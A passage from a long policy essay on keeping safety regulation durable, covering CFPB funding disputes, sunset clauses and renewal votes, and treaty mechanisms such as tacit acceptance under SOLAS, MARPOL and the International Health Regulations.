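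The CFPB's staff fell from 1,758 in 2024 to 1,174 by March 2026, and Vought had at one point planned to keep only 207. In July a judge approved an agreement with the staff union that put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). A Senate committee approved the president's nominee, Brian Johnson, by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September. If confirmed, Johnson will be able to decide whether to go ahead with the layoffs (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026).

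On 28 September a federal court in Oregon ruled for a group of states that had sued over the funding, holding that Vought's refusal was unlawful and unconstitutional and that his successor, Mark Paoletta, must request what the CFPB needs (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). Two other judges had reached similar conclusions (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

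The statute therefore helped, because it gave the states and the union a legal duty to sue over. If the agency had depended on Congress for its budget and its head had asked for less, they would have had nothing to take to court. But judges can more easily order a director to request money than decide how much to request, and they can't make the director use it to open investigations.

The main design mistake was making the transfer depend on a request from the director. An earlier acting director, Mick Mulvaney, showed the risk in 2018 when he requested nothing for one quarter and spent reserves instead. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the CFPB's director at will, so any president could then control the "guaranteed" money by choosing who requested it. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a compulsory minimum transfer in June 2026, in a bill listed by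 Congress.wiki's *Amend the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010* (2026), but a minimum would have been much easier to get in 2010.

The lower cap may do more lasting damage than the missed requests. The law now allows far less than the $729 million that Chopra requested, so a future director who wants to restore the CFPB to its 2024 size will need an act of Congress to raise the cap.

### Does guaranteed money escape democratic control?

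Critics of the CFPB's funding have a serious point. Regulation involves political choices as well as technical ones, and elected politicians use the yearly budget to review what an agency is doing and adjust it. An agency that never has to ask them for money can ignore them for longer. Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026) reports that Vought told Congress in July 2026 that the CFPB was "structurally defective" and should go through the appropriations process. Vought had himself refused to collect the agency's money, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

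Congress still controls the CFPB's funding formula, which it set by an ordinary vote and can change the same way, as it did in 2025. The CFPB's director also testifies to both houses twice a year, and the Government Accountability Office audits the accounts annually. Guaranteed funding prevents Congress from cutting off an agency's money through inaction or withholding it in a dispute about something else, so a majority that wants a weaker regulator has to say so openly and pass a law.

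This reply seems mostly right for the cost of basic enforcement, such as inspectors' salaries, but less convincing for an open-ended budget that one person controls. The CFPB's spending varied widely between directors, which the Congressional Research Service attributes partly to the director's near-total control of the budget. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee enough money for the inspections the statute requires and let legislators vote on anything above that. They could still express their priorities every year, and the agency could keep its inspectors through a year of deadlock.

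### Drafting the levy

The levy should have no expiry date. If legislators want to revisit it, the law can require a review on a set date while the levy stays in force. In the session before the latest lapse, some members of Congress proposed an oil spill tax of 10 cents a barrel with no expiry date, but it did not pass. A levy without an expiry date is probably easier to pass in the original law, when the disaster is recent and the industry is on the defensive.

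The rate should rise automatically with costs. The oil spill tax began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and would have needed to reach about 12 cents by 2025 to keep up with consumer prices. Congress raised it twice, but only to 9 cents. The Superfund oil tax is indexed and has risen from 16.4 cents to 18 cents since 2023 without a vote. A wage index suits an inspectorate better than a price index because inspectorates spend most of their money on staff.

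A trigger can raise the levy to refill the fund when the balance falls. American deposit insurance has a similar arrangement, in which premiums are set to keep the insurance fund above a legal minimum of 1.35 per cent of insured deposits. For a safety agency that costs $50 million a year, the law might set a levy of 10 cents on each of 500 million units to cover the full cost. If the balance drops below $50 million, the rate rises to 15 cents until the balance reaches $100 million. Starting from $40 million, the extra $25 million a year would bring the balance to $100 million in about two and a half years.

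The trigger should also cut the levy to a low rate when the fund is full and raise it again automatically when it isn't. A large balance gives the industry its best argument for ending a levy altogether, as the oil spill fund's $9.6 billion did. An automatic cut gives the industry relief, and an automatic increase means nobody has to find a majority to restore the levy after the next accident. Congress passed a version of this in 2005, which would have suspended the oil spill tax when the fund exceeded $2.7 billion, but in 2008 it removed that ceiling and kept an expiry date instead.

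Finally, the agency needs permanent authority to spend the money, at least up to the guaranteed minimum. The oil spill fund can pay out up to $150 million a year without a vote in Congress, so the Coast Guard can start responding to a spill even when Congress is in recess or deadlocked. The agency's money should arrive on fixed dates, without anyone having to request it, and the law should define its source clearly enough that lawyers can't argue the source no longer exists. The law can also exempt the money from apportionment, the process by which the president's budget office releases money to agencies in instalments. Dodd-Frank did this for the CFPB. A hostile director could still spend the money badly, so the statute should also state how many inspections the money is for.

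## Deciding whether the law should expire

Legislators who doubt a safety rule, or hope to get rid of it later, may vote for it only if it has a sunset clause. The drafter then has to decide whether their votes are worth the risk that the law will lapse.

### How an expiry date reverses the default

A permanent American statute normally stays in force until the House, the Senate and the president agree to end it, so its supporters need to win over only one of the three to keep it. A sunset clause gives that advantage to opponents, because the law expires unless all three agree to renew it.

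In 1789, the first Congress debated whether a tax on imports should expire. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). Elbridge Gerry, who wanted the tax to be easy to end, replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. For the same reason, a drafter who wants a safety rule to last can leave out the expiry date.

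How much the reversal matters depends on how often the veto points agree. Suppose each of the three has a 70 per cent chance of favouring the rule, independently of the others. A permanent law is almost certainly safe, because the chance that all three oppose it is only about 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). An expiring law with the same support will probably lapse, because it needs all three to favour it, and the chance of that is 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the three always agreed, both kinds of law would have a 70 per cent chance of surviving. An expiry date is therefore more dangerous to a rule where different parties share power than under a parliamentary government with a solid majority.

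A renewal vote adds to the ordinary risk of repeal. If opponents have a 5 per cent chance of repealing a rule each year, the rule has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. One renewal vote with a 40 per cent chance of passing lowers that to 24 per cent (0.60 × 0.40), and one with an 80 per cent chance lowers it to 48 per cent.

| Chance of repeal each year | Lasts 10 years, no expiry date | With one renewal vote, 80 per cent likely to pass | With one renewal vote, 40 per cent likely to pass |
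|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 98 per cent | 78 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 72 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 48 per cent | 24 per cent |

A 5 per cent repeal risk is high. The risk in the top row is closer to the rate at which narrowly approved state policies disappeared, and in that row nearly all the risk of losing the law comes from the renewal vote. Over ten years, one renewal vote with an 80 per cent chance of passing is as likely to end the law as a repeal risk of about 2.2 per cent a year.

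These figures may slightly understate the case for sunset clauses. Gersen points out that opponents have little reason to spend effort repealing a law that will soon expire anyway, so the yearly risk of repeal should fall as the expiry date approaches. If the clause deterred every attempt at repeal before the renewal vote, the rule in the bottom row would break even with a 60 per cent chance of renewal.

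An expiring law may also be easier to pass. Suppose a permanent version has a 50 per cent chance of passing and a temporary version has an 80 per cent chance. With the bottom row's figures, the permanent version has a 30 per cent chance of passing and then lasting ten years (0.50 × 0.60). The temporary version has a 38 per cent chance if renewal is 80 per cent likely (0.80 × 0.48), but only 19 per cent if renewal is 40 per cent likely. A drafter should accept a sunset clause only if it greatly improves the law's chance of passing and renewal looks fairly likely.

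### Should crisis laws expire?

Roberta Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that crisis laws should expire even when legislators have the votes to make them permanent. Her reasons are that legislators write these laws with little information and that the laws are hard to correct later. She proposes that each law lapse after five or six years unless the legislature reviews and re-enacts it.

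The premise about information is sound, within limits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, required outside auditors to vouch for companies' internal financial controls. Congress copied this requirement from a 1991 banking law, and Romano says nobody examined whether it suited public companies of every size.

But Romano also describes serious mistakes by regulators who had plenty of time. Central bankers and bank supervisors negotiated the Basel II agreement on bank capital from 1998 to 2004, without a crisis in their own countries to hurry them. Yet the rules encouraged banks to hold the mortgage assets at the centre of the 2008 crisis. If experts make such serious mistakes even without time pressure, that is a reason to review financial rules in general, and it weakens the case for singling out crisis laws.

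Romano's examples of slow correction are also persuasive. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the auditor requirement, and eleven to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reform laws often contain flaws, but argues that the flaws are usually short-lived. Romano quotes him as saying that agencies and legislators can fix them "without the need for mandatory sunsets". Romano has the stronger argument on the auditor requirement, at least, because the exemption took an act of Congress.

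Coffee's more serious objection is that the renewal vote would favour the financial industry. Investors are numerous and scattered, and few have enough at stake to organise. Financial companies are fewer, richer and better organised, so they usually get their way. A crash interrupts this by giving ambitious politicians a reason to organise investors, but the industry regains its advantage when the crisis passes. Coffee calls the result a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which Congress passes a strong law, agencies implement it hesitantly and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually weakens it. On this account, a five-year expiry date schedules the decisive vote for a time when the industry is strong again and few voters are paying attention.

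Romano replies that industry's opponents are better organised than Coffee allows. Unions, public pension funds and the lawyers who bring shareholder suits lobby on financial law between crises too. Companies also disagree among themselves, as large and small ones did over Sarbanes-Oxley. Romano adds that if an industry does dominate its regulators in private, Coffee should welcome a renewal debate in Congress, where there would be public hearings and press coverage.

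The reply about organised groups is fairly convincing for finance. It works less well for a rule about chemical tanks, where future victims can't organise in advance, although a union may speak for the workers. The reply about hearings is weaker, because publicity helps only if voters are paying attention. Romano expects voters to have moved on to other concerns by the time of the review, and warns that the review could become a formality. Hearings also don't change the number of veto points, so an industry can still end the law by persuading one house.

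Dodd-Frank's history supports Coffee and gives a rough idea of what an expiry date would have done. Congress passed the act in July 2010, so a six-year limit would have run out in July 2016, when Republicans controlled both houses. In June 2017, with a Republican president also in office, the House passed a bill to dismantle much of the act. The Senate never took it up, and in 2018 Congress settled for a narrower law that mainly helped small and medium-sized banks. Because Dodd-Frank was permanent, its opponents in the House needed the Senate's help to repeal it. If it had been expiring, they could have refused to renew it. They would probably have bargained rather than let the whole act lapse, but from a much stronger position.

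A scheduled review can also come before a law is fully in force. Romano (2014) reports in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that by July 2014, four years after Dodd-Frank passed, regulators had finished only 52 per cent of the rules it required and had not proposed 24 per cent. A five-year review would have judged a law that was only half in operation. Romano suggests postponing the review of unfinished rules until they are in force, but adds that legislators could reasonably treat a long delay as a sign that a rule was misconceived. The second suggestion is risky because it would encourage companies to delay a rule with lawsuits and then cite the delay against it.

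Romano also expects expiry dates to make lobbying less intense, since whoever loses a fight over a rule would know a second vote was coming. This is plausible, though the same groups might save their money for the second vote.

Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, restated the case with a comparison from evolutionary biology. Financial markets keep changing, so a law that fits them today may not fit them later. Regular re-enactment would let legislators improve it, much as mutation and recombination help species adapt. This explains well why laws need revising, but not which laws would survive a renewal vote. A legislature could easily drop useful laws that have weak supporters and keep bad ones that have powerful supporters.

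Romano is probably right that crisis laws need a later review, and Coffee is probably right about who benefits if a law expires without one. The two positions are compatible if the law requires a review but stays in force in the meantime.

### What the evidence on temporary laws shows

Gersen favours temporary laws more than Coffee does, at least for newly recognised risks. He argues that they let legislators learn more before committing themselves, allow time for public fear to subside, and give lobbyists who will have to come back for a renewal a reason to be honest.

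The argument about fear depends on when people misjudge a risk. They may well overestimate a danger just after a disaster. Gersen accepts that they may also have underestimated it beforehand. If so, they could underestimate it again ten years later, when the renewal vote is due.

Gersen tested these ideas on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorist attacks for three years. The results were mixed. Industry witnesses told Congress that private insurers could cover natural disasters but not terrorism, although insurers had relied on government help with natural disasters for decades and had asked three successive Congresses for more. Gersen calls this "something of an embarrassment" for the idea that repeated votes make lobbyists honest. He also notes that companies may behave differently under a law they expect to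 end, so legislators can draw the wrong lesson from a trial period. Still, Congress seems to have learned something from the first term, because it renewed the programme with somewhat higher thresholds for federal help.

He still recommends temporary laws as the normal response to new risks, but one mixed case is weak evidence for that. Kysar (2011) disagreed about information, arguing that sunset clauses do not tend to make lawmakers better informed or more flexible. Few researchers have studied how temporary laws work in practice, as Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov notes in an abstract on Election Law Blog.

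The American states have the longest experience with expiry dates for agencies. Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, and many other states soon copied it (35 by Romano's count, about half the states by Gersen's). Under these laws, legislators reviewed each agency on a fixed schedule, and any agency they did not renew closed. The reviews took a lot of time, especially for part-time legislators, and by 1990 enthusiasm had faded. Some states repealed their laws or switched to performance audits, though more than twenty kept some form of review. Romano reports that the early reviews closed some agencies, none of them major, and improved how others worked.

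This suggests that an established agency can usually survive an expiry date. But many of the bodies under review license workers such as barbers or architects, and the licence holders have a strong interest in keeping the board that limits their competition. A new safety inspectorate may not have a similar group to defend it.

Sunset review has regained some popularity. Texas reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025, and legislators adopted a substantial share of the recommendations, according to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes these reviews as a bargaining tool that gives legislators influence over agencies the executive would otherwise dominate. That influence could help if a governor or president is neglecting an agency's duties.

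The bargaining can also spread to matters that have nothing to do with the agency. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presided over the Texas Senate, held back a bill to renew the state's medical board because he wanted votes on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. Nobody had seriously proposed that Texas stop licensing doctors, but legislators renewed the board only in a special session that summer.

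Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt (2025) compared states over roughly 60 years and found that adopting a sunset law was associated with a rise in real income per person of about 27 per cent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. Quandt summarises the study in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*.

An increase of that size would require about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year for ten years, more than doubling a typical American growth rate. Reviews that closed no major agency seem unlikely to have done this. The estimate became meaningfully smaller when Jones and Quandt left out states without a good match for comparison, and some groups of states showed small or even negative effects. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which promotes regulatory sunsets. That is a reason to wait for others to repeat the result, though it does not make the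 result wrong.

Even a solid result would not settle whether a safety law should expire, because Jones and Quandt measured growth. A state might grow slightly faster for ten years by dropping precautions against an accident that happens once every thirty years.

### Three laws that had to be renewed

In 2006 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security set security standards for plants that hold dangerous chemicals, to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing them. The authority was temporary, and Congress extended it repeatedly, for several years through annual spending laws. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 sites. That July, the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Supporters in the Senate tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, but one senator, Rand Paul, objected, and the authority expired on 28 July. Inspections stopped, and so did checks of plant workers'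 names against the government's terrorist watch list. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme.

This outcome differs somewhat from what Coffee's theory predicts, because the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, wanted the programme renewed. The programme lapsed because its supporters could not get past one veto point before the deadline, and afterwards too few people felt the loss strongly enough to make Congress take it up again.

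The terrorism insurance programme met almost the same obstacle. In December 2014 Senator Tom Coburn blocked its renewal at the end of the session, and the programme lapsed on 31 December. This time Congress passed a renewal within days of returning, and the president signed it on 12 January 2015. In 2019, a year before the programme was due to end, Congress extended it to the end of 2027 as part of a large spending package.

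In November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Britain's Parliament took about two days to pass the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The act let police hold suspects for up to a week without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) notes that British governments often use sunset clauses for controversial laws that they pass quickly in a crisis. The 1974 act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting the powers for about 25 years. In 1983 Lord Jellicoe, who had reviewed the law for the government, recommended removing the word "temporary" from its title. The permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced the law in 2001.

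| Law | Who loses at once from a lapse | How renewal comes to a vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plant security | Few people notice, and the plants keep running | A separate bill in 2023, after earlier extensions in spending laws | Lapsed in July 2023 |
| US terrorism insurance | Insurers, property owners and their lenders | A separate bill in 2015, a spending package in 2019 | One lapse of 12 days |
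| British anti-terrorism powers | The police and the ministers in office | The government puts it to Parliament, where it has a majority | Renewed until permanent law replaced it |

The American terrorism insurance programme returned 12 days after it lapsed, but the chemical security programme did not. Who was hurt by each lapse explains this difference better than the strength of the opposition, since a single senator blocked each renewal. Before the insurance programme existed, the Mall of America went to court because its mortgage company was demanding terrorism cover at almost three times the price of its previous policy. Without the programme, owners and banks in many congressional districts could expect the same trouble. When chemical security lapsed, plants kept operating and no explosion immediately followed, so the people at risk lost some protection but faced no new costs.

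Renewal also depends on how it comes to a vote. A legislator who objects to one item in a spending package has to hold up everything else in it, which is much harder than blocking a small bill. The chemical security rules were renewed for years through spending laws, then lapsed when their renewal was a separate bill. In Britain, the government largely controlled what Parliament voted on. Labour, in opposition, voted against renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, but the powers continued.

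Three cases are too few to prove this, but another American law fits the pattern. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. The lapse benefited gun makers and hurt no organised industry.

A typical safety rule is more like chemical security than either of the laws that lasted. Companies want terrorism insurance and the government wants anti-terrorism powers, but a safety rule imposes costs on companies to protect people who may never know they were in danger.

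The British case also shows where a sunset clause makes sense. The risk with detention powers is that they will outlast the emergency, so it is reasonable to make the government ask for them again. Alexander Hamilton similarly defended the American constitution's two-year limit on army funding because he wanted legislators to reconsider regularly whether the country needed an army. With a safety duty, the greater risk is usually that it will end too early. A law that contains both emergency powers and safety duties can, for example, let the power to seize a plant expire after two years while the duty to inspect it continues.

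### Getting a second look without an expiry date

The simplest alternative to expiry is a review clause, which requires a report on the law but leaves it in force. Legislators can ignore the report, so the clause should also force a vote. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed this for regulatory programmes in 1982. He rejected sunset clauses because a minority in Congress could block renewal and so end a programme that the majority supported. Under his version, the recommendations would go to a vote automatically, and the programme would continue if Congress did not adopt them.

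Romano adds an expiry date to much of Breyer's procedure, but most of the details work just as well without one. A panel of outside experts, with its own budget and the power to get information from companies and regulators, would recommend keeping, changing or repealing the law. Congressional committees would have a fixed time to consider the recommendation before it went to the floor. The original law would also list the questions for the panel, because a review without criteria tends to lose focus. For a chemical storage law, these might include how many serious leaks occurred per hundred sites, what compliance cost a small plant, and which requirements inspectors never used. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* treats reviews as central to whether sunset clauses in emergency laws work, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from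 the review.

A legislature could also let the details expire but keep the duties. The statute could permanently require companies to store explosives safely and the agency to inspect them, while the technical limits in the agency's regulations lapsed after seven years. Somebody would then have to update figures that are likely to go out of date. Romano suggests a similar system in which regulations expire after five years unless independent analysis finds them worth their cost, and Congress votes on the agency's conclusion.

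If the detailed regulations lapse, the duty that remains may be too vague to enforce. The statute can prevent this with a strict fallback. Suppose the regulations allow a plant to store up to 50 tonnes of a chemical if it has modern sensors, and the statute sets the limit at 10 tonnes when no valid regulations exist. Companies would then lose immediately from a lapse, as property owners did with terrorism insurance, and would press the agency to renew the regulations on time. The agency might still renew them in a weaker form, so the statute should also set a minimum standard.

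A drafter can also write the clause so that the old rule ends when a new one comes into force, rather than on a fixed date. If Congress had written the chemical security law this way, one senator's objection would have left the old standards in place. An opponent could try to satisfy the clause with an empty replacement, so the law should require a named body, such as the safety regulator, to certify publicly that the new rule protects people at least as well. The certification is only as reliable as the body that issues it, and an American president can now dismiss the leaders of most regulators.

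If legislators insist on a real expiry date, the drafter should ask for a fast-track vote in return. The law would guarantee a vote in both houses by a set date, limit debate, and stop a committee or a single senator from holding up the renewal. Romano suggests copying the special procedure for budget bills, which prevents senators from using the filibuster to block a vote by prolonging debate. Supporters would still need a majority in each house and normally the president's signature. If a fast track raised the chance of renewal from 40 to 80 per cent, the rule in the earlier example would have a 48 per cent chance of lasting ten years instead of 24, compared with 60 per cent if it had no expiry date.

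Either house can change its own procedures, so a hostile majority could cancel the fast track before the vote. The drafter should therefore also ask for a late expiration date, ideally ten years or more after the main regulations take effect. By then inspectors will have a record to show, and companies will have paid for most of the equipment. The date should also fall at the end of a budget year, when supporters have the best chance of attaching the renewal to a spending bill that has to pass.

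## Binding other countries by treaty

A national legislature can undo every protection described so far without consulting other countries. A treaty gives other governments a reason to object to the change. If an accident's effects could cross a border, those governments may still want the rule after voters at home have forgotten the disaster.

### What a treaty adds

Foreign governments may notice a breach that nobody at home is looking for. If a country stops inspecting its reactors, its neighbours risk fallout without getting any of the electricity, so they have a reason to ask questions.

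A treaty can also become part of domestic law, but a country's constitution determines whether courts can enforce it and whether a later statute can override it. In France, a ratified treaty generally ranks above ordinary statutes, including later ones. In Britain, courts cannot enforce a treaty until Parliament passes an act, which a later Parliament can repeal. The US constitution makes treaties part of federal law, but Congress can override them with a later statute, and courts will not apply many of them until Congress has passed a law to carry them out.

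Leaving a treaty usually takes time. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that most international organisations make a member wait six months to a year after announcing its exit. The delay is most useful for keeping a country in when an election falls within it. In July 2020, President Trump gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump gave notice again on the first day of his second term, and the exit took effect in January 2026, three years before the end of his term.

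The Paris Agreement on climate change was harder to leave at first. No country could give notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, and the United States rejoined 107 days later. By 2025 the three years had passed, so a second exit took one year.

In the United States, a treaty can be easier to drop than a statute. Presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, and the courts have not stopped them. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no president has yet tested the ban. An American safety duty written only into a treaty may therefore have fewer veto points than one in an ordinary law.

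### What a treaty does not add

Most treaties include terms for leaving. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports that in a random sample of agreements from the United Nations' treaty register, 70 per cent had withdrawal clauses and 19 per cent had escape clauses, which let a member suspend its obligations for a while. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had neither kind of clause and no limit on their duration. Omitting a withdrawal clause makes it harder to leave, because international law presumes that a country may not withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, but few governments will sign such a treaty.

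The typical agreement in the sample also had an end date, which seems to raise the sunset clause problem again. However, Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a fixed term can make a promise more credible, and that governments often follow one finite agreement with another. The argument seems to suit safety rules less well than trade deals, where both sides lose something at once if the agreement ends.

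Treaties often do little to check compliance. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, finds that just over half of the sampled agreements had any provision for monitoring, and in some of those each country reports on itself.

### The nuclear conventions after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force the following month. It requires a country to warn the International Atomic Energy Agency and any states that could be affected when a civil nuclear accident may send dangerous radiation across a border.

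Governments could agree to the reporting duty quickly because it requires almost nothing of them until there is an accident. The convention lets each country judge whether a release is serious enough to report, and it has no penalty for failing to report. Radiation detectors in neighbouring countries probably do more than the convention to discourage concealment.

Countries took eight years after the Chernobyl accident to agree on safety standards. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, each member reports on its own nuclear power plants every three years, and the other members question it at a meeting in Vienna. The convention does not provide for inspectors or fines.

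A treaty obligation can achieve little, as Japan's case shows. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires "effective separation" between a country's nuclear regulator and anyone who promotes nuclear power. Japan joined in the 1990s but kept its regulator inside the industry ministry through four review meetings, until the Fukushima accident.

Members did not tighten the convention after Fukushima either. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed them to bring old reactors closer to the standards for new ones. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. Both conventions are still in force in late 2026, with their obligations unchanged. Peer review and the private inspections that operators arrange through the World Association of Nuclear Operators may improve plants in ways that are hard to measure, but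 peer review could not make a government reorganise its ministries.

### Ships and tacit acceptance

The Titanic sank in April 1912 with lifeboat places for about half the people on board, and some 1,500 died. In January 1914, governments signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The First World War kept it from coming into force as planned, and later versions replaced it, the current one dating from 1974. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and caused a huge oil spill. Governments responded with treaties on compensation and, in 1973, with MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships.

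Under the older system, an amendment came into force only after a set share of members, such as two-thirds, had formally accepted it. This caused long delays, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for both treaties. A government could hold up an amendment just by not completing the paperwork, even if it had no objection.

Governments solved this with a procedure called tacit acceptance, which counts silence as consent. Under SOLAS it works like this for most technical rules:

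1. A government proposes an amendment, and IMO sends it to every member at least six months before the vote.
2. A committee open to all parties to the treaty adopts the amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.
3. IMO sends the adopted text to every party, which starts a period for objections. The standard period is two years, but the committee can choose a shorter one of at least a year.
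4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it comes into force six months after the period ends, for every party that has not objected.

Suppose a treaty has 150 members, of which 80 accept an amendment, 10 object and 60 never reply. The amendment fails under the old rule, which requires 100 acceptances, but passes under tacit acceptance, because silence counts as acceptance and blocking the amendment would take 51 objections.

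The procedure also gives companies a date to plan for. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, calls this crucial and notes that amendments to MARPOL take effect no earlier than 16 months after adoption. Routine updates still go through this way. For example, since January 2026, a SOLAS amendment adopted in May 2024 has required ships to report containers lost at sea.

### Why port inspection works

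A country that registers ships earns fees from their owners and may not want to annoy them with strict inspections. Under SOLAS and MARPOL, however, the country where a ship docks can inspect it too. Inspectors start with the ship's certificates. If these are missing, or the ship's condition gives clear grounds for doubt, they look more closely, and they can keep a dangerous ship in port until the owner repairs it. Groups of countries share their results, so a ship with a bad record is likely to get more inspections elsewhere.

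Ports can detain a ship without first seeking agreement at a diplomatic conference, and each day of detention costs the owner money. Ports also apply the rules to ships from countries that never joined the treaty, so owners gain little by registering ships in those countries. This makes the system less dependent on any one government. If a new government loses interest in ship safety, ships registered in its country still have to satisfy inspectors in foreign ports such as Rotterdam and Singapore.

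### Where tacit acceptance stops working

Tacit acceptance cannot bring a rule into force if members refuse to adopt it. In April 2025, an IMO committee approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and put a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. The framework was not a response to a disaster, but governments planned to add it to MARPOL by tacit acceptance, so it tests the procedure on a costly and disputed rule.

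The United States threatened trade and port restrictions against countries that supported the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. In October 2025, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone adoption for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. Several delegations also wanted to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. By November 2026, some were arguing that compulsory payments did not belong in the part of MARPOL that the framework would amend, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

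The committee's next session ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. Members will negotiate a new text in April 2027, and the rules would now come into force in 2029, two years later than planned (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the new text as weaker than the measures agreed in 2025. But most countries still backed the core of the original design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

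If silence counts as consent, opponents have to fight a rule before it is adopted, as they did here. The case also shows a drawback of relying on ports to enforce safety rules. A large trading country can also use access to its ports to punish governments that vote for a rule it dislikes.

### The health regulations after SARS

SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003, killed nearly 800 people. Chinese officials concealed the scale of the outbreak for months. In response, WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. A country must now assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours and notify WHO within 24 hours if it could be an international emergency. A country that restricts travel more than WHO advises must have scientific grounds and, if the disruption is significant, send WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

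COVID-19 was a hard test of these rules. WHO's office in China learned of the first cluster of cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website, without a formal notification from the government. A month later, WHO declared an emergency and advised against travel restrictions. Many countries imposed them anyway, often without sending their reasons on time or at all. WHO could ask countries for an explanation but could not penalise them.

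The travel advice itself may have been wrong. New Zealand, for example, kept deaths low for a long time with the help of a closed border. The failure to report is harder to excuse, since writing to WHO takes a government very little effort.

The International Health Regulations also have a form of tacit acceptance. WHO's members adopt a change by vote, and it binds every country that does not reject it by a deadline. Members used this procedure in 2024 to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The changes came into force for most countries in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. Tacit acceptance can therefore keep a treaty up to date even when its enforcement is weak.

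In May 2025, WHO's members also adopted a separate pandemic agreement, with 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. They left the most disputed part for an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous germs and what they get in return, including vaccines. Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex for the assembly of May 2026. No country can sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it comes into force and binds any government.

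Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American exit from WHO may have made the pandemic agreement possible, because the remaining members had more similar goals. That is plausible, since the United States had stopped negotiating before the vote. But the United States had been WHO's largest funder, and WHO planned to cut about a quarter of its staff after losing the money. Argentina announced that it would leave too.

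| | Nuclear conventions | SOLAS and MARPOL | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Other members, using each country's own report | Inspectors in foreign ports | WHO, mostly using countries' own reports |
| Cost of a breach | Embarrassment | The ship stays in port | Embarrassment |
| How rules change | Members must accept an amendment | Silence counts as consent for most technical rules | Silence counts as consent |
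| Late 2026 | In force, obligations unchanged | In force and regularly updated, but climate rules stalled | In force with the 2024 changes, which the United States rejected |

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues spent ten years collecting studies that measured the effects of treaties. According to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. In 2022 they published a meta-analysis of the 82 better studies.

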